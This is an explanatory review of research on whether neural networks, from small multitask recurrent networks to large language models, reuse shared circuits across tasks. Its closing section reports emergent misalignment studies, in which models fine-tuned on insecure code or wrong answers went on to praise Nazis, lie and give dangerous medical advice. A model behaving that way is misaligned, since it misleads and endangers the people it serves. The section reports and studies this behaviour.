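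*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) summarises the reason. Suppose that neither "cat" nor "dog" appeared in training, and that the network has separate input weights for each token at each position. Nothing in training distinguishes the two tokens, so the trained network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is the same for "cat cat" as for "cat dog", and the network can't detect whether the tokens match. The proof does not directly cover Li and Webb's perceptron, and their test did not address the case of unseen tokens. In the comparison of architectures, each token appeared in about 2,000 training prompts, so the test prompts were new combinations of familiar tokens.

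### A second task and a larger model

Li and Webb repeated the main experiments on a task that requires linking things to their properties. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". A network can solve this by giving each name and its property a common label, such as "first pair" or "second pair". In a version of the flip test that swapped these labels, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token was tied to one role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies. A perceptron again reached 100%. Variety again had the same kind of effect, but the abstract labels still worked in many networks or prompts even when the data was fully tied.

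The mechanism for ABA and ABB only partly matches the one in large language models. Yang and colleagues studied Llama3-70B, which solved 95% of such problems after two examples, and found three stages. Symbol abstraction heads first represent the roles. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills this role. Ablating any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while ablating other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were gone.

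Li and Webb's networks developed only the first kind of head and used the rotation in place of the other two. Li and Webb suggest that the remaining stages may require more rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this. Llama's roles are not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues found that the first two groups of heads retained some information about specific tokens, which might explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

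## Networks trained on many cognitive tasks: shared parts and separate modules

Modular arithmetic and rules such as ABA involve only one or two kinds of task. Neuroscientists have trained networks on more varied sets of tasks, taken from experiments in which animals see a stimulus and respond to it. Many of these tasks share steps, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. A network could therefore learn one mechanism for each step and use it in every task that needs it, instead of learning a separate mechanism for each task.

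### One network, 20 tasks

In 2019 a group of neuroscientists trained a single recurrent network with 256 units on 20 such tasks, mixed at random. The stimuli were directions on a circle and arrived through two channels, called modalities. Separate rule inputs, one per task, indicated which task to perform. In the Go task, the network had to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task, in the opposite direction. In delayed versions, it had to remember the stimulus before responding. In decision tasks, it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli.

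To measure how much a unit contributes to a task, the researchers varied the stimulus and calculated the variance V of the unit's activity. To compare two tasks, A and B, they used the fractional task variance:

FTV = (V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B).

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.3 in task B scores 0.5.

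The units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of the tasks. Most clusters corresponded to a step shared by several tasks rather than to a single task. For example, one cluster specialised in the Anti tasks, and another was active in decisions both with and without a delay.

Two tasks presented stimuli in both modalities and required the network to ignore one modality. The researchers found three groups of units. Silencing the first group made the network fail when it had to attend to the first modality, and silencing the second made it fail when it had to attend to the second. Silencing the third group impaired all the decision tasks. The first two groups select the relevant stimulus and inhibit each other. Both feed into the third group, which makes the decision, so each task combines a specialised circuit with a shared one.

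The researchers also tested whether they could build a task's instruction from those of other tasks. They switched on the rule inputs for Anti and Delayed Go and subtracted the one for Go. The network then performed Delayed Anti well. It had already trained on that task with the task's own rule input, so only the instruction was new. A similar combination failed for tasks that required judging whether two stimuli matched, so this method of combining instructions worked for only some of the tasks.

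### A memory that two tasks share

Clusters show which units work together but not what they compute. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studied these computations in networks trained on up to 15 similar tasks. It looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A dynamical motif is a set of fixed points, together with the activity around them, that carries out one computation. For example, a ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity that settles anywhere on the ring stays there.

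One network learned MemoryPro, in which it had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and MemoryAnti, in which it had to respond in the opposite direction. If the stimulus is at 90°, the network works as follows:

1. Before the stimulus appears, the rule input sets a different starting point for each task.
2. While the stimulus is present, the activity moves towards one stable fixed point in MemoryPro and a different one in MemoryAnti.
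3. When the stimulus disappears, the activity settles on a ring that both tasks use. Its position represents the required response, which is 90° in MemoryPro and 270° in MemoryAnti.
4. At the signal to respond, the ring rotates into directions that affect the output, and the network responds.

To check that both tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input in small steps from one task's value to the other's. The ring was present at every step and moved smoothly. For a pair of tasks with less in common, the relevant fixed point jumped, which suggests separate motifs. But the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another path between the two inputs, so this test gives stronger evidence that tasks share a motif than that they don't.

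Networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise still shared motifs, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the sharing comes from steps the tasks have in common, and that gradient descent may also contribute. Gradient descent could do so by learning shared features faster, as in simple multi-task networks. A network trained only on MemoryPro used the same ring for remembering and responding, so a part can also be reused within a single task.

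Three of the 15 tasks had steps with their own motifs, and they were largely the same three tasks in networks of different designs. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice task. The networks used largely overlapping directions in their activations for four of the tasks. The fifth task presented the options one after another, which required memory, and the networks used directions for it that were almost unrelated to those for the other four.

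Shared motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues first trained a network on two tasks that together contained the steps of MemoryAnti. To teach it MemoryAnti, they then trained only the 256 weights of the new task's rule input and left the 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged. The network learned the task about as quickly and as well as one first trained on all 14 other tasks. When the earlier tasks did not include an opposite response, learning was much slower or failed. Learning therefore depended on whether the earlier tasks contained the right steps rather than on how many tasks there were.

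Brains may reuse parts in a similar way. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that when monkeys switched between three related tasks, their brains used the same directions of neural activity in more than one task, but engaged those directions differently for each task.

### Why related tasks lead to a common format

Tasks can share a mechanism only if the network represents the relevant information in the same way for each of them. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, measured how many tasks it takes for a network to develop such a shared representation. Each stimulus had five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry. The network received only a scrambled version, in which each input unit responded to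 particular combinations of the variables' values. Each task was to decide whether a randomly weighted sum of the five variables was above a cut-off.

The researchers call a representation abstract if what a simple decoder learns about one part of the stimulus range also holds in the rest. They used two tests:

- They trained a linear classifier on a new yes-or-no question, using stimuli from only half of the range, and tested it on the other half. This is like learning to tell red from blue on round berries and then trying it on long ones.
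- They trained a linear regression to predict the exact value of a hidden variable, again using one half of the range for training and the other for testing. This is stricter, because small distortions in the representation lower the score.

Networks trained on one or two tasks kept little information beyond the answers and did poorly on both tests. The classifier passed 90% accuracy when the network had trained on eight tasks, and the regression explained more than 80% of the variation with nine. When each question applied to only part of the stimulus range, networks needed 14 tasks to reach these levels on both tests.

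This happens because many answers depend on a few variables. If x lists the D hidden variables and each row of a matrix A holds the weights for one of P tasks, the correct answers depend only on the signs of the numbers in Ax. These numbers can vary in at most min(P, D) independent directions, so 15 tasks that depend on five variables give at most five directions. Training strengthens activity along these directions because each one helps with many tasks.

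More tasks also force the network to keep track of the sizes of variables. Suppose it must determine whether x₁ is positive, whether x₂ is positive and whether their sum is positive. The first two tasks need only the signs. The third also needs the sizes, because (2, −1) and (1, −2) have the same signs but their sums are 1 and −1.

This argument explains why the activity has about five main dimensions, but it does not prove that each variable is represented along a straight line. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved an approximate version of this in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, for networks that receive noisy observations and give the best possible probability for each answer. The proof requires at least D tasks, with dividing lines that differ enough to cover all D directions. The recurrent networks they trained developed abstract representations when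 given D or more tasks.

The proof depends on the noise. Suppose the average of the observations has a typical error of 0.2. If the network gives a probability of 84% that a stimulus lies above a dividing line, its best estimate of the stimulus must be about 0.2 above that line. Distances from enough different lines determine all the hidden variables. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the line the stimulus was on.

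Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on unrelated tasks, which they made by dividing the range of stimuli into cells and giving each cell a random answer. These tasks alone did not produce an abstract representation. But when a network trained on 15 related tasks and more than 45 random ones, its representation remained strongly abstract. The network apparently used a common format for the related tasks and added smaller, separate components for the random ones.

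### Learning addition twice

In these networks, all the tasks used the same stimulus inputs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether a network would reuse an operation it needed in two places. The network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units.

To find the weights that each sum needed, the researchers froze the trained network and learned a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. They chose a mask that kept as few weights as possible while the network could still compute a + b. They then removed exactly those weights and tested both sums:

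| Network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, using mostly separate weights, even though they did not have to compute both sums at the same time. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, and a recurrent network that did the same gave similar results.

When a network instead learned addition and multiplication with the same input and output units, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

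They suggest this is because routing information is difficult to learn. To use one adder for both sums, the network would have to convert both pairs of numbers into the same internal format and send each result to the right output. The weights that move the information also transform it, so nothing makes the two formats match. Saxe and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on shared pathways by setting the routing by hand. In the cognitive tasks, shared input units remove much of the problem.

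Sharing also requires routing, which may not be worth learning for only two sums. This experiment can't show whether a network would learn a single adder if it needed addition in a hundred places. A related experiment suggests that networks may share only when they run out of unused weights. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of different pixel scramblings, and the weights used for earlier tasks were frozen. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, but the network reused few weights in later layers until it had almost no free weights left. Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared motifs even with plenty of capacity, but they learned their tasks together and could adjust the shared parts to suit all of them.

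Separate weights can also limit generalisation. Csordás and colleagues studied networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions. When they kept only the weights needed for some combinations of commands, the networks did badly on other combinations that followed the same rules. The networks had therefore learned some combinations separately.

### Separate modules that work together

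The type of weight penalty also affects whether a network develops separate modules. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* compares penalties in a network that is trained on five related calculations and tends to be more specialised in its deeper layers. Weight decay penalises squared weights, which favours spreading a computation over many connections. For example, replacing one weight of 1 with four weights of 0.25 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25. A penalty on the weights' absolute values is the same in both cases, and it also pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

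With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the researchers could extract a small set of weights for each calculation that still performed it but did worse on the others. With a penalty on squared weights, or no penalty, the sets were larger and preserved their own calculations less well. The deepest hidden layer changed the most. Its score for how far each weight's influence was concentrated on a single calculation rose from 0.28 without the absolute-value penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. Each calculation had its own output units, which probably encouraged specialisation in the deeper layers.

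These specialised modules were still reusable. The researchers used the addition module to compute a + b, then passed the result and a to the multiplication module, which gave a(a + b). With stronger penalties, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network, without further training. But the researchers themselves connected the modules, so the network did not have to learn the routing that Csordás and colleagues found difficult.

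Networks trained on the same tasks can also differ in how modular they are because they saw different inputs. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) reports that groups of specialised units develop for complex behaviour, such as context-dependent tasks, only when the inputs vary along few dimensions. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) finds that variables get separate units when the combinations of values they take are spread widely enough.

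### The choice of measure

Whether a network appears modular also depends on what researchers measure. In the 2019 study, more than 80% of the networks with ReLU units or softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU), whose activity has no upper limit, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh units (activity from −1 to 1) or rectified tanh units (activity from 0 to 1) formed only two clusters, the fewest the method allowed, and seemed to use the same units for every task.

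In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared softplus networks, whose units can only be positive, with tanh networks on 11 of the tasks. They first looked at Anti and DM1, a decision task that requires no opposite response. They counted a unit as specialised if one task accounted for more than three quarters of its variance across the two (an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5). By this measure, 74% of units were specialised in a softplus network, but only 30% in a tanh network.

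A network can keep two tasks separate even if every unit takes part in both. Suppose two units always change by equal amounts, in the same direction in task A and in opposite directions in task B. If each unit varies as much in one task as in the other, its FTV is 0. But the sum of their activities changes only in task A, and the difference changes only in task B. Removing the sum would therefore disrupt task A and leave task B intact.

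Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations and removed them to see which tasks suffered. They scored each separation by taking the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones. If removing A's part costs 60 percentage points on A and 10 on B, and removing B's part costs 50 on B and 5 on A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Negative results count as 0. For Anti and DM1, the scores were:

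| What the researchers removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore has separate modules for these tasks, but they don't line up with individual units. Driscoll and colleagues had already found signs of this. They explain that when units' activity can't be negative and training penalises it, using different units for different computations is the easiest way to keep them from interfering. Tanh networks can separate computations along any directions. This doesn't explain why networks with rectified tanh units, whose activity can't be negative either, formed so few clusters in the 2019 study.

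A flexible enough search might find modules that don't exist, so Saha and colleagues ran the same analysis on tasks that share computations. The score never exceeded 0.052 for DM1 and a version with a delay, or 0.048 for DM1 and a version that required ignoring one modality, so the method does not separate every pair of tasks. In a separate experiment with motion and colour, the learned maps scored 0.26, while random maps that distorted the activity just as much scored about 0.001.

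However, two tasks can have a low score without sharing everything. The delayed task needs the same comparison as DM1, plus a memory. Removing the memory could impair only the delayed task, but removing the comparison would impair both. The score would then be close to 0, even though the memory is a separate part.

Weights are also worth examining because, as Csordás and colleagues note, two computations can pass through the same units but use different weights. Tests on units, directions and weights can therefore give different results for the same network.

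### Parts and combinations

For tasks like these, variety should favour shared parts that the network combines differently for each task. Suppose, as an illustration, that a set of tasks has two response rules (same or opposite direction), three kinds of timing and two modalities. Choosing one of each gives 12 tasks from seven parts. If each part takes 1,000 bits and each task's instruction takes 100, the shared parts and instructions take 8,200 bits, while separate circuits with three parts each would take 36,000. A third modality would add six tasks but only one part, raising the totals to 9,800 bits with sharing and 54,000 without. The advantage of sharing therefore grows with the number of combinations.

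When a task needs an entirely new computation, the network develops a part that no other task uses, as happened with three of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks. Training on more varied tasks can therefore increase both sharing and specialisation, and a network can be highly modular because its parts are shared. Only the two studies of abstract representations, by Johnston and Fusi and by Vafidis and colleagues, systematically varied the number of tasks. The other experiments show that networks often reuse parts across related tasks, but they don't show how many combinations it takes before reuse becomes the easier solution.

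## Large language models: which circuits are reused across tasks

Language models learn from a much wider mixture of tasks than any of the networks discussed so far. Ordinary text contains translation, arithmetic, code and argument, with no markers between one task and the next. Researchers have found some circuits that these models share across tasks, but they have also found large collections of narrow rules, sometimes within a single calculation. Variety alone may therefore not be enough to produce shared circuits.

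### One circuit in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP blocks with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced how the features influenced each other on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing activations in the original model.

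One of their examples asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In French, the main steps are:

1. The word "petit" activates features for small size, which the English and Chinese words also activate.
2. The word "contraire" leads to activity in features for opposites, in the middle layers at the end of the prompt.
3. Together, these activate features for largeness, which again are not tied to one language.
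4. Other features track that the text is French, partly from the opening quotation mark. They combine with the features for largeness to produce a French word.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the diagrams, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", and swapping the language features changed the language of the answer. This is strong evidence of a shared circuit, although the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed.

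To measure sharing more widely, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in more than size.

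The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are successes. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't fully explain the step from "opposite" to "large", which works partly through attention. The shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English words than on those in the other two languages.

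### Two tasks with mostly the same attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had earlier found, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, that GPT-2 Medium reuses circuit components between two tasks that look quite different. In the first, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave an apple to" with "Anna". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them.

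The researchers patched activity along individual paths between attention heads to find out which heads affected each other and the answer. In the names task, some heads detect that "Ben" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then reduce attention to "Ben", and mover heads copy the remaining name. In the colours task, heads also start by detecting a repeated word, here the object in the question. Content gatherer heads, rather than inhibition heads, then pass on which object the question is about, and the mover heads copy its colour. Both tasks used 25 (78%) of the 32 most important heads.

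GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name in the first task but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active in the colours task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

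The size of this gain is weak evidence of what the model could do on its own, because the researchers had to know the right answer to redirect the heads. The effect on the rest of the circuit is more informative. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads, which they had not changed, attended less to the wrong colours. Inhibition and copying therefore work together in the colours task as they do in the names task, once the inhibition heads attend to the right places.

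The 78% overlap isn't typical, because the researchers chose the colours task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the names task. In another task they examined, which requires a year later than a given one, only four of the circuit's 18 components were also in the colours circuit and three in the names circuit. For naming a country's capital, four of the 16 components were in both the colours and names circuits, and all four were mover heads. As in the recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, reuse seems to depend on which steps the tasks have in common.

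### When overlap misleads

Merullo and colleagues also looked briefly at larger versions of GPT-2. Five of the ten most important heads for the names task were also among the top ten for the colours task in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. The lack of overlap in GPT-2 XL seems to conflict with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. However, five of GPT-2 XL's top heads for the names task played the same role in the colours task, though they were not among the most important heads for that task.

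*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that circuits can overlap less without their mechanisms becoming more separate. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using five sets of words that differed in frequency. The share of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. Yet connections found for only one set became more interchangeable. In the smallest model, they improved accuracy on the other sets 81% as much as on their own, and in the largest, 97% as much.

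Even repeating the extraction with new words of the same frequency gave a different circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three attempts, although the circuits worked equally well on each other's test data. The overlap was probably low because larger models have more redundant routes. The extraction method removes connections whose loss makes little difference. If either of two connections would suffice, small differences in the inputs can determine which one the method removes and which it then has to keep. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

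The same redundancy could explain why the top heads in GPT-2 XL did not overlap. The copying experiment doesn't prove this, because it varied the words within one task rather than the task itself. The control with two separate routes to an answer showed that the experiment's tests can detect real differences between mechanisms.

High overlap can be misleading too. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the universal core, instead of only the connections they had selected, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A count of shared heads, like the 78% in GPT-2 Medium, therefore doesn't show that two tasks use the same connections between those heads. Two tasks that both end in a yes-or-no answer may also share only the parts that produce the answer, and not the parts that do the reasoning before it (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*,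 2026). The repair of the colours task is better evidence than the overlap, because it tested what the shared heads do.

### A narrow rule with many uses

Arithmetic provides evidence both for reuse and for a collection of special cases. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two parallel paths to add 36 and 59 and get 95. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

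The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

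This feature computes only one entry in a table of single-digit sums, but the model uses it in many kinds of text, so it belongs to a shared circuit. In terms of the break-even calculation, one addition table that serves sums, citations and astronomical records takes less space than a separate table for each. The model must still recognise that a citation calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this.

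### Arithmetic by many heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four other language models, mainly Llama3-8B. Their prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 1,000. By patching one part of the model at a time, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

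Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. Most follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or has a particular remainder after division.

None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. Suppose three neurons each add one point, the first to numbers from 150 to 180, the second to numbers from 140 to 160, and the third to numbers ending in 8. Then 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets three points, and every other number gets at most two.

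An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers removed all the neurons matched to one type of rule at a time. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy further.

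The model therefore neither looks up each sum nor follows a single procedure like the rotation method in small networks trained on modular addition. Its rules still compress a great deal. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and the researchers analysed 3,200 important neurons for each operation, which is more than 150 sums per neuron. Compression pressure can therefore produce a method that covers many cases but is not a uniform algorithm.

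About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest were also important for at least one other operation.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics would give way to a more general mechanism as training continued. They examined saved versions of the model Pythia-6.9B, from the first that was good at arithmetic, at training step 23,000, to the last, at step 143,000. The heuristics accounted for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy throughout, and the final set formed gradually. Unlike in grokking, no more general mechanism took over late in training, though a longer run might have ended differently.

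The researchers based the types of rule on patterns they could recognise, so the analysis may have missed structure less obvious to people. These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time could more easily learn to add column by column, as children do.

### The same output from disordered parts

A patchwork can be hard to detect because it may produce perfect output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The main example, a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train a network of the same design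 to reproduce the skull.

The two networks produce nearly identical pictures in different ways. Each neuron has a value for every pixel, so the researchers could display it as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the width of the mouth while leaving the skull recognisable. In the trained network, the patterns are jumbled and become symmetric only in the output layer, and changing the weights distorts the picture.

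Kumar and colleagues call this kind of disorder a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations in language models as well as in these small networks.

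The comparison shows that networks with the same correct output can be organised in either way. It is weaker evidence about language models because each network learned only one image, so the experiment did not vary the number of tasks. The evolved network also had a very different history. It descended from simpler networks, and its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. An earlier experiment used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce fixed target images, without people choosing which images to evolve further, and produced much larger networks than the originals. The history of the search may therefore matter more than whether it uses gradients.

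For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two lists. But a model can also fail because a shared circuit receives poor information. GPT-2 Medium got about half of the colour questions wrong even though it used most of the same attention heads as in the names task. Telling these explanations apart would require patching or ablation experiments on both kinds of list.

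Kumar and colleagues also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's approximate method of addition as a sign of fracture. But in the citation example, the model reuses parts of that method in an unrelated context, so a calculation can be fractured internally and still serve many tasks.

Their explanation of fracture suggests that training on varied tasks could sometimes make it harder for those tasks to share circuits. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas people usually learn arithmetic first. Calculus requires some arithmetic, but early in training the model has no reliable arithmetic to build on, so it may develop separate shortcuts for use in calculus. If this is right, the order of the tasks matters as well as their number, though the researchers have not tested this in a language model.

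*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) extends this work by adding a pressure towards regular activations during training. The resulting patterns looked more like those of the evolved networks, and the change also affected generalisation in grokking experiments. If internal order depends partly on such pressures, more varied data may not be enough to produce it.

### Do more tasks leave fewer solutions?

A more optimistic view is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues describe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so on this view a sufficiently varied set of tasks leaves few ways for a network to represent the world. They expect models to become more alike as the models learn to do more. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also tended to be more alike in which images they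 represented as similar.

Any network that solves tasks A and B also solves A, so adding B can shrink the set of solutions but never enlarge it. If 1,000 representations are possible and each task independently rules out half of them, five tasks leave about 31 and ten leave about one. But a larger network may start with more possible representations. If it starts with a million, ten tasks still leave nearly 1,000. And a task that needs the same information as earlier ones may not rule out any more.

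The skull networks show a more serious gap in the argument. The orderly and disordered networks give practically the same colour for every pixel, so further training on pixels from that picture couldn't favour one over the other. Tasks constrain what a network computes, but something else, such as compression pressure, has to favour computing it with shared parts. Huh and colleagues propose a bias towards simple solutions as a separate reason for convergence, but the skull experiment suggests that this bias isn't always strong enough in ordinary training.

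The hypothesis also concerns similarity between models, which is different from reusing circuits across tasks within one model. In the experiment with maps of cities, training on more tasks made the networks' maps more alike, but each network could still have a separate circuit for every task.

### Models with built-in specialists

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP block in a transformer layer with several, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The separation into experts is designed, but training determines what each one does, so experts need not correspond to subjects such as biology or law.

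Measurements of this kind of specialisation vary between models. Mixtral, released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer. Its developers found that it sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to much the same experts. Which experts it used depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. For example, it consistently sent indentation in code to the same experts. OLMoE has 64 smaller experts per layer, and these showed clearer preferences for particular subjects and words.

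*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares which experts models activate for the same text in different languages. The experts varied by language in the early and late layers but were much more alike in the middle layers, the same pattern that Lindsey and colleagues found for features. Models also performed better in languages whose middle-layer routing was more similar to that of English. Steering the router towards experts that were often active for the same task in English improved results in other languages by 1% to 2%, so the shared routing probably contributes to performance.

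Experts are not circuits, however, because two tasks can use different neurons within the same expert, and a circuit can run through several experts in different layers. Developers also usually add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts, which affects which experts process which tokens independently of the tasks.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

None of these studies controlled how varied the language models' training was. The versions of GPT-2 differ in size, and the comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku also involved a smaller model, so neither isolates the effect of more tasks. A larger model may share more features because it has learned each language better. Training after the initial text prediction may also have changed its circuits. In small transformers, by contrast, experimenters could vary the vocabulary and the number of rules and observe symbolic mechanisms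 appear.

Language models would need a similar experiment. Researchers could train models of the same size on the same amount of text, but with different numbers of languages or different kinds of text that require addition, and then repeat the feature swaps on each. They would have to compare models that perform equally well, since adding languages leaves less text for each. Kumar and colleagues propose a smaller version, in which one network learns to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually far more. At some point the network might learn that all skulls are symmetric and use one mechanism for both sides, or it might just add more patchwork that fits the pictures better.

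## Fine-tuning on narrow data: when the broad change is the easier one

Few researchers can vary a large language model's pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, but many can fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on a small dataset, and measure how far the change spreads. In the best-known example, fine-tuning on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects, which shows that broad changes don't require varied data at every stage of training.

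### Insecure code and its controls

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. These included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

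The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

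Two controls suggest that the flaws in the code mattered, not just the coding. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the broad change. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause it either when the requests explained that the code was for teaching, at least on the original questions.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one subject caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not.

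### Forcing a narrow solution

A model fine-tuned on narrow, harmful data could fit it by giving bad answers only on the training topic. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that this narrow solution exists but that training needs an added constraint to reach it. They fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and penalised them for changing their answers on other topics. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original model's. With this penalty, the models learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on other topics.

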